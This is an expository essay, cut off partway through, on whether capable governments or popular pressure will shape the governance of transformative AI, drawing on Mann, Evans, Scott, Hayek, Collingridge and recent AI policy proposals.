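# State capacity and popular pressure in the governance of transformative AI

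## The question and its terms

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Governing it means deciding who may build it, what tests it must pass, who pays for the harm it does and who shares in the gains. People who study the subject disagree about who will make these decisions in practice. Much of their disagreement concerns two claims about politics that are much older than AI.

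One claim is that a capable government can steer a technological transition. A modern state can license, inspect, tax, subsidise and forbid. Before most voters have heard of a technology, the state can hire people who understand it, and it can keep to a plan for longer than protesters can keep protesting. If this claim is right, the main task is to build a competent government early.

The rival claim is that reform from above fails unless people outside government demand it and monitor how it is carried out. This claim is related to the political scientist James C. Scott's critique of state planning. Officials hear most often from the businesses they regulate. When nobody outside government has demanded a rule, officials can easily delay it, weaken it during drafting or leave it unenforced without consequences.

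There is historical evidence for both sides, sometimes in the same event. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, point out that governments needed modern administrative bureaucracies to build the welfare state. They also describe social security and formal collective bargaining as ways democratic states adapted to the mass mobilisation that industry had made possible. The same reforms can therefore be read as the work of a capable state that delivered them or of a movement that demanded them.

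### What "transformative" means

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. His rough definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed definition gives several ways to qualify. AI would qualify if it could do everything that human scientists do in developing another technology, which then drove the transition. It would also qualify if it could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. A third way is for an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to become the main driver of the transition.

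On Karnofsky's definition, AI could be transformative without being artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means one that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. A system that was superb at reading scientific papers and designing experiments but poor at much else would be neither, yet it could still be transformative.

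People easily underrate the size of the change. His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

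Defining a technology by its effects is awkward for regulators, because nobody can be sure that a system qualifies until the effects have arrived, and even then people might disagree. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, for instance about what counts as a radical change in welfare, wealth or power. Lawmakers therefore have to target something they can identify today, such as frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

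### Two kinds of state power

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It requires information, expertise, money, legal authority and the means of enforcement, and a government that lacks any one of these may achieve nothing with the others.

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished this ability from a government's freedom to do as it likes. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann 1984) defines despotic power as the range of actions that a state's leaders can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who could have anyone beheaded on a whim if the person was at hand, but had difficulty reaching her subjects once they were out of sight. A modern tax office cannot have people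 killed on a whim, but it can assess and tax income at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850.

Since a state can have much or little of each, he arrived at four ideal types:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Assyria, Rome | Authoritarian: roughly, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

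Mann hesitated to use the word "bureaucratic" because of its negative connotations, but he kept it because a bureaucracy organises well yet cannot set its own goals. Groups in society set those goals, and the state's machinery enforces their decisions. He argued that elected politicians and permanent officials can make life miserable for an individual, but their power to change the fundamental rules is feeble without "the backing of a formidable social movement".

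This exposes an ambiguity in the claim that a capable government can steer a technology. It may mean that the government can carry out a decision to steer, and by Mann's account democracies have plenty of power to do that. It may also mean that the government can make that decision over the objections of powerful groups, and in this respect the democracies he describes look weak. The rival claim also needs qualifying, because a movement that wins the argument over goals still needs a state that can achieve them.

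Despotic power may reduce a state's capacity. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably given up some of their reach into society in exchange for despotic power, and he noted that neither mobilised its people for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) warns that states can also use infrastructural power for despotic ends, especially in wartime, but it describes this power as reciprocal, with benefits for firms and civil society.

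### Technocratic government and popular pressure

In a technocratic government, appointed experts and officials settle policy with limited public involvement. State capacity concerns whether their decisions take effect, so a ministry full of specialists with no inspectors is technocratic but lacks state capacity. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, uses civil aviation as his example of technocratic governance that works, with safety rules that are among the best enforced anywhere and largely harmonised across countries. Direction from above is a broader term for steering a technology through decisions by governments and their experts, including elected ministers as well as appointed regulators.

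Popular pressure means efforts by people outside government and industry leadership to change policy through votes, protest, strikes, boycotts, lawsuits or local refusal. Most of the research concerns social movements, a narrower subject. In *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) study movements that mobilise ordinary citizens for sustained political action to make up for a lack of power. They count lobbying and press conferences as well as marches, but leave out business associations and treat public opinion separately. Under the broader definition used here, a town that votes down a planning permit exerts popular pressure whether or not a movement is behind it.

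Amenta and colleagues have good reason to keep opinion separate, because opinion puts little pressure on anyone when the issue has low salience. Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, as distinct from what they think of it. A person can tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules and then vote based on the price of food.

Popular pressure need not favour regulation. In *Advocacy Organizations in the U.S. Political Process*, Andrews and Edwards (2004) define advocacy organisations as groups that make claims in the public interest that promote or resist social change and conflict with the interests or values of others. This definition covers groups campaigning to keep a technology legal and cheap as well as groups campaigning to ban it.

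State capacity and popular pressure can grow together. Bullock and colleagues borrow Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's image of a "narrow corridor", in which free societies survive because the state and the organisations of society keep each other in balance. People push back when the state overreaches, and they also demand that it govern well.

### Which force will prevail, and which should

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda written at Oxford, distinguishes two subjects that people often confuse. "AI politics" is the study of how firms, governments, publics and researchers actually contend with one another, while "AI ideal governance" is the study of what arrangements we would want if we could choose them.

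Who has the power to set rules for AI is a separate question from whose rules would be better. A movement can be strong enough to impose a rule and still be wrong about the danger, and a ministry can draft an excellent rule but have no way to get it adopted. People may confuse the two questions when they favour one side. Someone who admires expert regulators may start to talk as if regulators will win, and someone who thinks the public ought to decide may read too much into the latest demonstration. Evidence about influence doesn't show whose rules are better, so we also need a standard for judging them. Schiff writes that supporters of public participation expect it to make AI more accountable and legitimate, while sceptics doubt that people with little knowledge of AI can take part effectively, or worry that companies will stage the consultation for show.

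The questions overlap in one respect. If a rule works only while outsiders monitor it, a public that fought for the rule may help make it work. The same rule handed down by experts might do less good.

### Four stages of a rule

A force can shape a rule at four points. The first is the agenda stage, when people with authority start to treat a matter as one they must deal with. The second is the decision stage, when they commit to a binding rule instead of a study or a promise. The third is the rule's content, meaning what it requires, of whom and with what exceptions. The fourth is enforcement, which covers who checks compliance and what happens to those who break the rule.

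Amenta and colleagues use much the same division, but they place a law's content before its passage, since legislators normally vote on a finished text. The order varies in practice because governments often commit to act long before anyone has drafted the details. Andrews and Edwards add access to the places where decisions are made, and gradual changes in an institution's priorities and resources.

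An invented case shows why the stages matter. The company that runs the docks in a port city uses an AI system to control its cranes. For a year dockworkers complain of near misses, but the city council never discusses them. In March a crane drops a container and injures two people. In April the dockworkers strike for nine days, and nearby residents join the picket. In May the council debates the cranes for the first time, and in June it votes to require a human override. So far the dockworkers have succeeded at two stages, the agenda and the decision.

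The council then has to write the rule, but it employs no one who understands the cranes, so its lawyer works from a draft that the company supplies. The text published in November requires that "a qualified person" be able to stop each crane, but it lets the company decide who is qualified and lets one person watch twenty cranes at a time. The company has got the content it wanted. It also in effect controls enforcement, because the pickets have long since gone home and the city's one harbour inspector visits by appointment.

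Suppose the city also has a safety office with three engineers and the legal right to read the cranes' logs. The strike still forces the vote, but the engineers write the text and make unannounced inspections to enforce it. State capacity makes the difference in drafting and enforcement, the two stages where the dockworkers were weakest. It did not help them at the start, when the council could have acted on a year of complaints but did not.

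The research fits the first half of this story fairly well. Amenta and colleagues report that protest has most influence early, at the agenda stage, and Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) suspected that movements win attention in the US Congress more easily than they win the policy they want. Scholars still disagree about how much movements matter overall. Some of those whom Amenta and colleagues review credit movements with most important political change, and others think movements rarely have much influence. Most of the research doesn't help settle the dispute, because it consists of case studies of the largest movements, which are the most likely to have had some effect.

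### What would count as evidence

Timing is the obvious place to start. The council ignored the cranes for a year and took them up within weeks of the strike, which suggests that the strike caused the change, although the accident came before the strike and might have been enough by itself. Walgrave and Vliegenthart (2012), in *The complex agenda-setting power of protest*, recommend following political attention over time and controlling for rival causes, such as what other political actors were pushing for. Even a careful study of timing can miss the effect of pressure when officials expect a strike and act before it happens.

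Records of what decision-makers said and wrote help with this. Politicians sometimes have reasons to deny that they gave way, and sometimes to claim that the public demanded what they already planned to do. A private note from a councillor who fears another week of pickets is therefore better evidence than her speech. Drafts also help. If the November text repeats the company's wording, we know a good deal about who shaped the content.

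The best check is to compare a similar place where one of the forces was missing. Suppose a second port has the same cranes and a similar accident but no strike, and its council adopts the same override rule in the same summer. The strike at the first port then mattered less than it seemed to. A third port, with a strike but no engineers, would show what pressure can achieve without capacity. Real places never match this closely, and the comparison becomes less reliable the more they differ.

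A law that follows a protest is therefore weak evidence that the protest caused it. Researchers usually expect advocacy to affect policy, but Burstein (2020), in *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail*, observes that the results disappoint them more often than not. The opposite mistake is to judge a movement only by whether it achieves its own programme. Amenta and colleagues note that a movement can miss its stated goals and still win a great deal for the people it represents. It can also provoke repression and leave them worse off.

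### The companies

The crane operator was neither government nor public, but in the first version of the story it shaped the rule more than anyone else. AI companies are in a similar position. Schiff notes that they carry out most AI research and development, including most of the work on frontier models, and employ much of the strongest expertise. They also know things about their data and models that outsiders do not, so a regulator may have to ask them what there is to regulate. That dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

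Companies are well organised for ordinary politics too. Andrews and Edwards cite an earlier survey of interest groups based in Washington, in which 38% came from the for-profit sector and about 24% were citizen groups. These shares give some idea of who is present when policy drafting starts, though they don't measure influence.

Some rules involve hardly any government. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, map the regulation of international business on a triangle whose corners are states, firms and non-governmental organisations. They found that business had mostly fought mandatory rules on labour conditions, human rights and the environment, while a growing number of large firms accepted voluntary ones. Some firms adopted largely symbolic codes of conduct, hoping to prevent legislation. An AI developer can also decide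 by itself to pause the training of a model, without any rule in force or popular pressure to do so.

The companies differ in what regulation they want, and some sometimes favor more of it. Abbott and Snidal add that individual firms support rules that benefit them economically, and Schiff finds AI companies asking for consistent rules so they don't have to comply with many conflicting ones. A government that passes a strict AI law may therefore have had help from a company that expected the law to hurt its competitors more.

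## The argument that a capable government can direct a technological transition

The argument that a capable government can direct a technological transition starts from the powers of the state. A government can compel a company to hand over its test results, tax its activities, and forbid it to operate without a licence. It can also buy enough to create a market, and sign treaties with the governments of the company's foreign rivals. Large firms can match some governments in spending, and a few professions license their own members, but no company or campaign has all of these powers.

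Some AI risks seem to require a government that can do several things at once. Suppose a developer trains a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The government has to find this out, perhaps from a company that would rather not disclose it. It also has to hold back the release, raise money for vaccines in case the model leaks, and agree on limits with countries whose own developers are a few months behind. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes a similar point about the atomic bomb. However much one trusts markets, it is hard to argue that private individuals should be free to buy nuclear weapons.

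The premises show that an effective rule requires state action, but it doesn't quite follow that whoever holds these powers decides the outcome, because someone else may choose the rule. A minister may use a licensing power as a movement demands or as an industry prefers. Supporters of the argument therefore need cases in which officials picked a direction for an industry and the industry followed.

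### Ministries that built industries

Postwar Japan is the classic case. In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, the political scientist Chalmers Johnson (1982) argued that the speed and form of Japanese growth can't be explained without the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). For years the ministry controlled access to foreign currency and foreign technology, so manufacturers that wanted either had to deal with its officials. It could also steer cheap loans and tax relief towards the industries it favoured. Johnson acknowledged, however, that the state was not always the dominant force.

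MITI often missed its targets. Its policies for aircraft, petrochemicals and electronics produced results far from what officials had intended. In the early 1960s it wanted fewer carmakers, so that each could produce on a larger scale, and it backed a bill that would have given it more power. The bill failed in parliament, and Honda, until then a motorcycle company, started making cars anyway.

The sociologist Peter Evans (1995), in *Embedded Autonomy*, tried to explain why some states are better than others at directing technological change. He compared the computer industries of Brazil, India and Korea in the 1970s and 1980s. He thought arguments over how much a state should intervene were sterile, and asked instead what kind of intervention each state used.

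Evans's answer, "embedded autonomy", has two parts. Officials need autonomy so that they pursue a common goal instead of selling favours one by one or serving the industry's interests. This autonomy comes from a coherent civil service that recruits on merit and offers long careers. Officials also need to be embedded, with close working ties to firms, so that their plans reflect what those firms can do. Evans contrasts Korea, where the state promoted industrial change, with Zaire, where it extracted wealth and gave nothing of value back. Brazil and India fall in between.

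An AI regulator would also need to be close enough to developers to know what they are training and independent enough to refuse them. The Korean officials had leverage because they controlled credit and protection from foreign competition, which companies badly wanted. A regulator that cannot offer money or withhold a licence has much less leverage.

### Public money and Operation Warp Speed

The economist Mariana Mazzucato extended the case to the United States. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argued that public agencies had taken the early risks that private investors avoided, although people tend to credit the technology industry to private founders. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which relies on technologies the government funded. The Pentagon's research agency paid for the network that the internet grew out of and the project that led to the voice assistant Siri, and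 the US military built GPS. She complained that the public had carried the risk while companies kept most of the reward.

That complaint weakens her book as evidence that governments can direct a technological transition. The Pentagon paid for the early internet without planning online shopping or social media, and it had little say over either when they came. Public funding made the technology possible, but companies made most of the later decisions about its use. The French reactor programme comes closer to government direction, because a state-owned utility ordered the plants.

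Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, is a closer example of a government directing technological change, because officials set both a goal and a date. They announced it on 15 May 2020 with nearly $10 billion and wanted the first doses by January 2021. By October the budget had reached about $18 billion. The programme backed six vaccines and paid for manufacturing before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked, so that production would not delay a successful one. On 22 July it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine. In August it ordered 100 million doses from Moderna for about $1.5 billion, having already helped to pay for the vaccine's development. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

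Pfizer had turned down federal money for development, so it's hard to say how much Operation Warp Speed sped up the first vaccine. Moderna depended on the programme much more. Delivery was less impressive. Officials had talked of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of December, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then. State and local health departments had to organise the injections, and they had received little federal money for the work.

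### Hammond's Leviathan and Aschenbrenner's forecast

Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, is mainly concerned with what happens if the state is too weak. His essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) starts from the Hobbesian premise that when technology makes individuals more able to harm one another, the result is either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. Hammond holds that weakening the state doesn't make people freer, because individual rights and the rule of law developed under central governments that could tax and administer well.

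Hammond also thinks the size of government depends partly on the cost of monitoring people. He cites research on the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905, which found that railways and the telegraph helped it grow by letting politicians monitor distant officials. AI should make monitoring cheaper again. But Hammond expects private organisations to adopt it much faster than liberal governments, which also face constitutional limits on surveillance. He predicts that those governments will become weaker relative to the rest of society, and proposes that they use AI themselves and give up the functions it makes obsolete. He makes a strong case that people need a capable state, but he is not at all confident that they will have one.

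Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, was more confident. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he forecast that the US government would take charge of the leading AI project by about 2027 or 2028, because officials would not leave superintelligence to a start-up once they understood what it meant for national security. Winter and Bullock summarise the result as a ban on private work and a government "AGI Manhattan Project" costing trillions of dollars. Aschenbrenner also allowed for a looser arrangement, though, in which the companies survived but worked for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

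His forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it is too early to judge. But as of October 2026, private companies still owned and ran the leading projects, and federal policy had in some respects moved away from government control. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and the government then abandoned a proposed rule that would have required developers to report their safety tests and security measures. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock described frontier development in the United States as almost entirely unregulated.

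The Department of War's contract dispute with Anthropic fits Aschenbrenner's picture better. The department took or threatened steps that included shutting the company out of defence supply chains and forcing it to modify a model. Winter and Bullock describe this as an apparent abuse of powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. The dispute suggests that officials will coerce a leading developer when they want something from it. But that falls far short of taking over its research, and a government can get a great deal from a company by being an important and threatening customer.

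### Radical optionality

Winter and Charlie Bullock (not the Bullock who wrote with Hammond) try to make the argument work without a forecast. The Institute for Law & AI, where both work, published their essay, *Radical Optionality: Governing Transformative AI Under Uncertainty*, in April 2026. They assume that transformative AI might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build. They conclude that governments should hold off on restrictive rules for now, while they gather information and hire people who could write and enforce such rules later.

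The strategy is "radical" because of the spending. Winter and Bullock would accept a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted because of what is at stake in the other 5%. That reasoning alone would justify almost any expense, so their case depends heavily on the claim that the following measures would hardly slow innovation.

| Measure | What it involves | US position in the essay |
|---|---|---|
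| Reporting and transparency | Companies give sensitive findings to a federal agency and publish the rest; audits come later | California and New York require some publication |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report grave dangers even if nobody has broken a law | California covers some safety staff; a federal bill is before Congress |
| Information sharing | Agencies, allies and companies exchange findings about risk | The UK and US institutes share some test results |
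| Flexible rules | An agency defines "frontier model" and updates the definition | California's vetoed SB 1047 put a fixed cost threshold in the statute |
| Evaluations | Government and independent bodies test models | The federal testing centre needs a statute and more money |
| Security | Standards protect trained models from theft | Some work on voluntary standards exists |
| Hiring | Faster recruitment, better pay and a reserve of outside experts | Agencies struggle to fill technical posts |
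| Pre-emption | Congress overrides state laws only after settling a federal approach | The Senate struck out a ten-year ban on state AI rules by 99 votes to 1 |

SB 1047 shows why proponents of this argument care about definitions. The bill, which California's legislature passed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and it had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed runs, but a threshold based on cost would still have soon become outdated. An agency could have changed it far sooner than a legislature.

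The abandoned federal reporting rule is a less encouraging example. By Winter and Bullock's estimate, it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months, and the companies had not objected to the basic idea. It still ended when a new president took office. If a rule that required so little can disappear this way, capacity that rests on an executive order is fragile, and building it takes political support as well as money.

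The strategy also leaves open who decides when to regulate. Winter and Bullock admit that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) suggests that rapid progress might cause a surge in public demand for regulation, and that companies may then welcome a government able to respond competently. On that account, officials prepare the rules and plan their enforcement, but popular pressure may still force the decision to regulate.

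### Whether governments have the capacity

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who want government to work. Jennifer Pahlka founded Code for America, which brings technologists into public services, and later worked in the Obama White House. In *Recoding America* (2023) she argued that politicians focus on passing laws and treat implementation as a detail for junior staff. One of her examples is an online application for veterans' health care that worked only with a particular combination of browser and document reader. The department's computers tended to have that combination, so officials thought the form was fine, but many veterans couldn't open it.

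She also describes how rules become more rigid as they pass down a hierarchy. A law requires something sensible, a department turns it into guidance, and a manager who fears an audit treats every line of the guidance as compulsory. By the time the requirements reach a programmer, no one remembers which ones come from the law. So a government can have money, legal authority and political backing and still produce something useless. HealthCare.gov, the federal health-insurance website, had all three when it failed at its launch in October 2013.

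*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) argues that US agencies need expertise to regulate complicated technologies, but the more expert they become, the harder it is for courts, Congress and the public to follow what they do. Lawmakers and judges have responded by requiring records, reasons and consultation. Each requirement made a particular kind of decision easier to review, but they rarely removed old ones. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, took three years to change one number in its standard for fine-particle pollution. It had to process 700,000 comments, and it wrote a 200-page preamble even though the law asks for a "concise" statement.

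Caputo argues that this procedure favours organisations that use it often. A campaign may send a million form letters, but the agency's lawyers focus on the technical submissions from companies that might sue. Those companies then have a reason to oppose changes to the procedure. Firms that sell tax software, for instance, have lobbied against simpler filing. In Evans's terms, the agencies have become embedded and lost much of their autonomy.

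Recent court decisions make the problem harder. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ended Congress's long-standing power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Winter and Bullock's proposal to let an agency define "frontier model" could probably survive the first ruling if Congress delegated the task explicitly, and Caputo notes that the Court declined in 2025 to revive a doctrine against such delegation. The second ruling does more to weaken the idea that experts can keep to a plan until protests fade, because agency heads now have to fit their plans to the current president's wishes.

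The usual reply is that capacity can be built. In *Learning as infrastructure*, Ballesteros (2025) argues that governments should budget for continuous training as they do for any other utility. She points to Singapore, which requires an AI literacy course for all public servants, and to the United Arab Emirates, which trains chief AI officers. These programmes show commitment, but basic AI literacy does not equip a civil servant to check a developer's safety tests. Britain's AI Security Institute is better evidence that governments can build capacity. It has about ten times the funding of its US counterpart, and two successive governments have made hiring researchers from leading companies one of its performance targets.

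HealthCare.gov also supports the reply. A small group of engineers got the site working within about two months, and about eight million people had signed up for insurance through the new exchanges by the following spring. But the government brought those engineers in only after a humiliating public failure, and it may not get a second attempt with a dangerous AI system. Caputo hopes AI will help by letting agencies process huge records and letting courts and citizens question them. His account of companies defending old procedures suggests that somebody would have to fight for these changes.

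### From steering investment to restraining a technology

Even if governments can build the capacity, most of the successes that supporters cite involved promoting an industry or technology. Japan wanted more steel, Korea wanted a computer industry, and the United States wanted vaccines quickly. Evans says he studied only one of the state's tasks, promoting industrial growth, and he separates rules that encourage companies from "custodial" rules, which mainly police them. Johnson likewise contrasted the Japanese state, which set goals for industry, with the American state, which regulated how companies competed. Neither book shows that officials who are good at building an industry would be good at restraining one.

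Restraining a technology is probably harder than promoting it. A company that fears a ban has a motive to hide capabilities that it would show officials to win a subsidy. Promotion can also succeed despite many failures. Only three of the six vaccines that Operation Warp Speed backed had US authorisation by the end of February 2021, and people rightly called the programme a success. A regulator that stopped only three of six dangerous models would have failed. MITI's record also suggests that restraint is harder, since even in its strongest period the ministry tried to keep companies out of the car industry and failed to stop Honda.

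Yet restraint worked inside Operation Warp Speed. In the autumn of 2020 the FDA asked for a median of two months of safety data after the last dose before it would authorise a vaccine for emergency use. White House officials resisted because this made approval before the November election very unlikely, but the agency published the requirement anyway. It was helped by nine vaccine developers, which had publicly promised in September not to seek approval until large trials supported it. They had good reason to fear a vaccine that people didn't trust.

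The FDA also had a legal advantage. No company could sell a vaccine without its permission, so the companies had to produce the evidence and wait. US law gives no agency that kind of control over the release of a frontier model. Winter and Bullock argue against creating an FDA-style licence now, because they think governments predict technology badly and the rules would be hard to undo. They prefer incentives where possible, such as making good security a condition of federal contracts. Restraining companies this way is more like promoting a technology, but it works only on companies that want the contract.

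## The argument that reform from above goes wrong

Suppose a health ministry orders every emergency department to use the same AI system to rank patients by urgency. A nurse who opposes the order might say that the ministry doesn't know how her department works, that nobody can tell yet how the system will affect patients, and that hospitals won't be able to go back once they have retrained their staff. She might have heard that the company selling the system helped write the order. Or she might suspect that managers want the system mainly to employ fewer nurses.

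These complaints about direction from above rest on different premises, so someone who accepts one can consistently reject the others, although people often treat them as a single argument.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | What it favours instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | People close to a problem know things that plans and statistics leave out, and officials work from plans and statistics | Central plans fail where local knowledge matters | Markets, or officials who consult and adapt |
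| Timing | Nobody can foresee a technology's effects early on, and by the time they appear people depend on it | Officials act blindly or late | Technologies and decisions that people can reverse |
| Interests | A rule can bring large gains to a few companies and small costs to everyone else, and the few organise better | Regulation mostly serves the regulated industry | Less regulation, or different political support for the regulator |
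| Power | Those who control a technology choose its direction, and they choose what suits them | Most people gain only when organised groups force a change | Popular pressure, with a state able to act on it |

### What officials cannot know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against proposals to run a whole economy on one plan, because much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places. One of his examples is a shipper who earns his living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half-empty. The shipper can't pass what he knows to a ministry as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may be what matters. The planner therefore has to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

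The man on the spot also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek thought he could learn enough from prices. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without having to know why the price rose.

James C. Scott shared Hayek's worry about planners but not his confidence in markets. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he argues that the problem begins with what he calls legibility. Officials can tax and administer only what they can record, so they simplify. His opening example is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials cared chiefly about the timber's annual revenue. Their records left out the leaves that people fed to cattle, the bark they used for medicine and tanning, and the grazing and charcoal-making in the forest.

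Between about 1765 and 1800, foresters built a science on this narrow view. They and their successors then made the forests fit it, clearing mixed woodland and planting straight rows of conifers of one species and one age, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up, but the second did much worse. The trees mature so slowly that the damage took about a century to become clear.

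That was a costly mistake, but Scott was more concerned with human catastrophes, and he thought these needed four conditions at once:

1. The state has simplified nature and society so that it can administer them.
2. Its planners believe in "high modernism", an uncritical confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific lines.
3. An authoritarian government is willing to use force to carry out the plan.
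4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

Tanzania in the 1970s met all four conditions. Julius Nyerere's government ordered rural people to live in planned villages and moved several million of them, often to sites officials had picked for being near a road. Many farmers ended up a long walk from their fields, on land they didn't know. Harvests fell, though drought was partly to blame.

Critics reply that these cases are mainly evidence against dictatorship. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares Scott's list to blaming a wildfire on undergrowth, a dry season, strong winds and a committed arsonist. Scott concedes much of this, writing that high modernism could lead to reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. In the chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism*, he calls working representative institutions by far the most important barrier to the worst schemes,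 and admits that popular prejudice often obstructed doctors and engineers whose knowledge could have saved millions of lives. The disasters he describes therefore give little reason to distrust experts who answer to voters. His forest example is harder to dismiss because democratic governments make the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale, as with the online form that many US veterans couldn't open.

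The knowledge argument also has little force against hazards that only specialists can detect. A nurse may notice that the ranking system keeps underrating elderly patients who don't complain, but she can't learn from her work, or from the price the hospital pays, that the model behind it could help someone design a virus. Someone has to run tests designed to find that out. Hayek accepted that a well-chosen body of experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although he added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. Many experts on frontier models work for the developers, but companies can write down test results, unlike the shipper's knowledge, and governments can demand them.

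Hayek's argument doesn't help people who want popular control of AI, though they sometimes borrow it. A national campaign that wins one rule for every hospital overrides the man on the spot just as a ministry would, and officials can learn from a demonstration that people are angry but not much about local conditions. Scott is more useful to protesters. He denied that his book was a case for Hayek's free markets, because large companies also impose uniformity where it is profitable. He suggested that the state might sometimes defend local variety against the market, and mentioned strikes in France that had interrupted its preparations for a common European currency.

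### Too early, then too late

The foresters of Prussia and Saxony couldn't have known in 1800 what their successors knew a century later, and by then the conifers were already planted. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, called this kind of trap the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

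AI developers face this problem acutely when they decide how to release a model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it if something goes wrong. But if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone who has copied them can keep using the model, whatever the company or a regulator decides.

In political arguments, each side tends to use only one half of the dilemma. Opponents of early rules say that nobody knows the effects yet, while supporters say that it will soon be too late. Collingridge concluded that people should stop relying on better forecasts and make decisions they could easily correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), list several of his recommendations, including keeping a range of technical options open and making experts less dogmatic. He also preferred systems made of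 many small units to those that depend on a few large ones with specialised and expensive infrastructure. A hospital that followed his advice would try the ranking system in some departments and keep its nurses in practice at ranking patients themselves. The frontier AI industry, with a few companies building enormous data centres, is nearly the opposite of what he recommended.

Winter and Bullock's strategy of radical optionality resembles Collingridge's advice, since it also postpones commitments that would be hard to undo. But most of their measures keep the government's options open by making it better informed, whereas Collingridge wanted the technology itself to stay easy to change. Even a well-informed government may find that hospitals can no longer work without a system it wants to withdraw.

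It is less clear whether the dilemma favours popular pressure. Genus and Stirling complain that researchers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect the rest of Collingridge's work, including his aim of giving people who are normally excluded a say in where a technology goes. They also report the criticism that official public engagement exercises remain marginal while the important commitments are made elsewhere, often earlier. Protest tends to come late too, because people usually mobilise after they have seen harm, when change has become expensive.

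The dilemma is a matter of degree, however. Genus and Stirling point out that experience with similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes with a technology they don't yet understand. Late control can also succeed. Manufacturers had been putting ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans for decades when governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By 1996, industrialised countries had almost stopped producing the main ones. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, which helped a great deal.

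### Who gets the rule they want

Even a ministry with good information and good timing may use them to serve someone other than the public. The economist George Stigler thought this was normal, and argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries acquire regulation much as they acquire other things that raise their profits. An industry may want the state to subsidise it, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. In return, it can offer political parties the votes and resources they need. Voters have little reason to study a rule that costs each of them a few dollars. ProMarket (2021) traces part of this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a compact group organises more easily than a large, scattered one.

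Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. One of his examples was US quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, when a cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been just as attractive to the industry. He argued that refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new company that entered the business.

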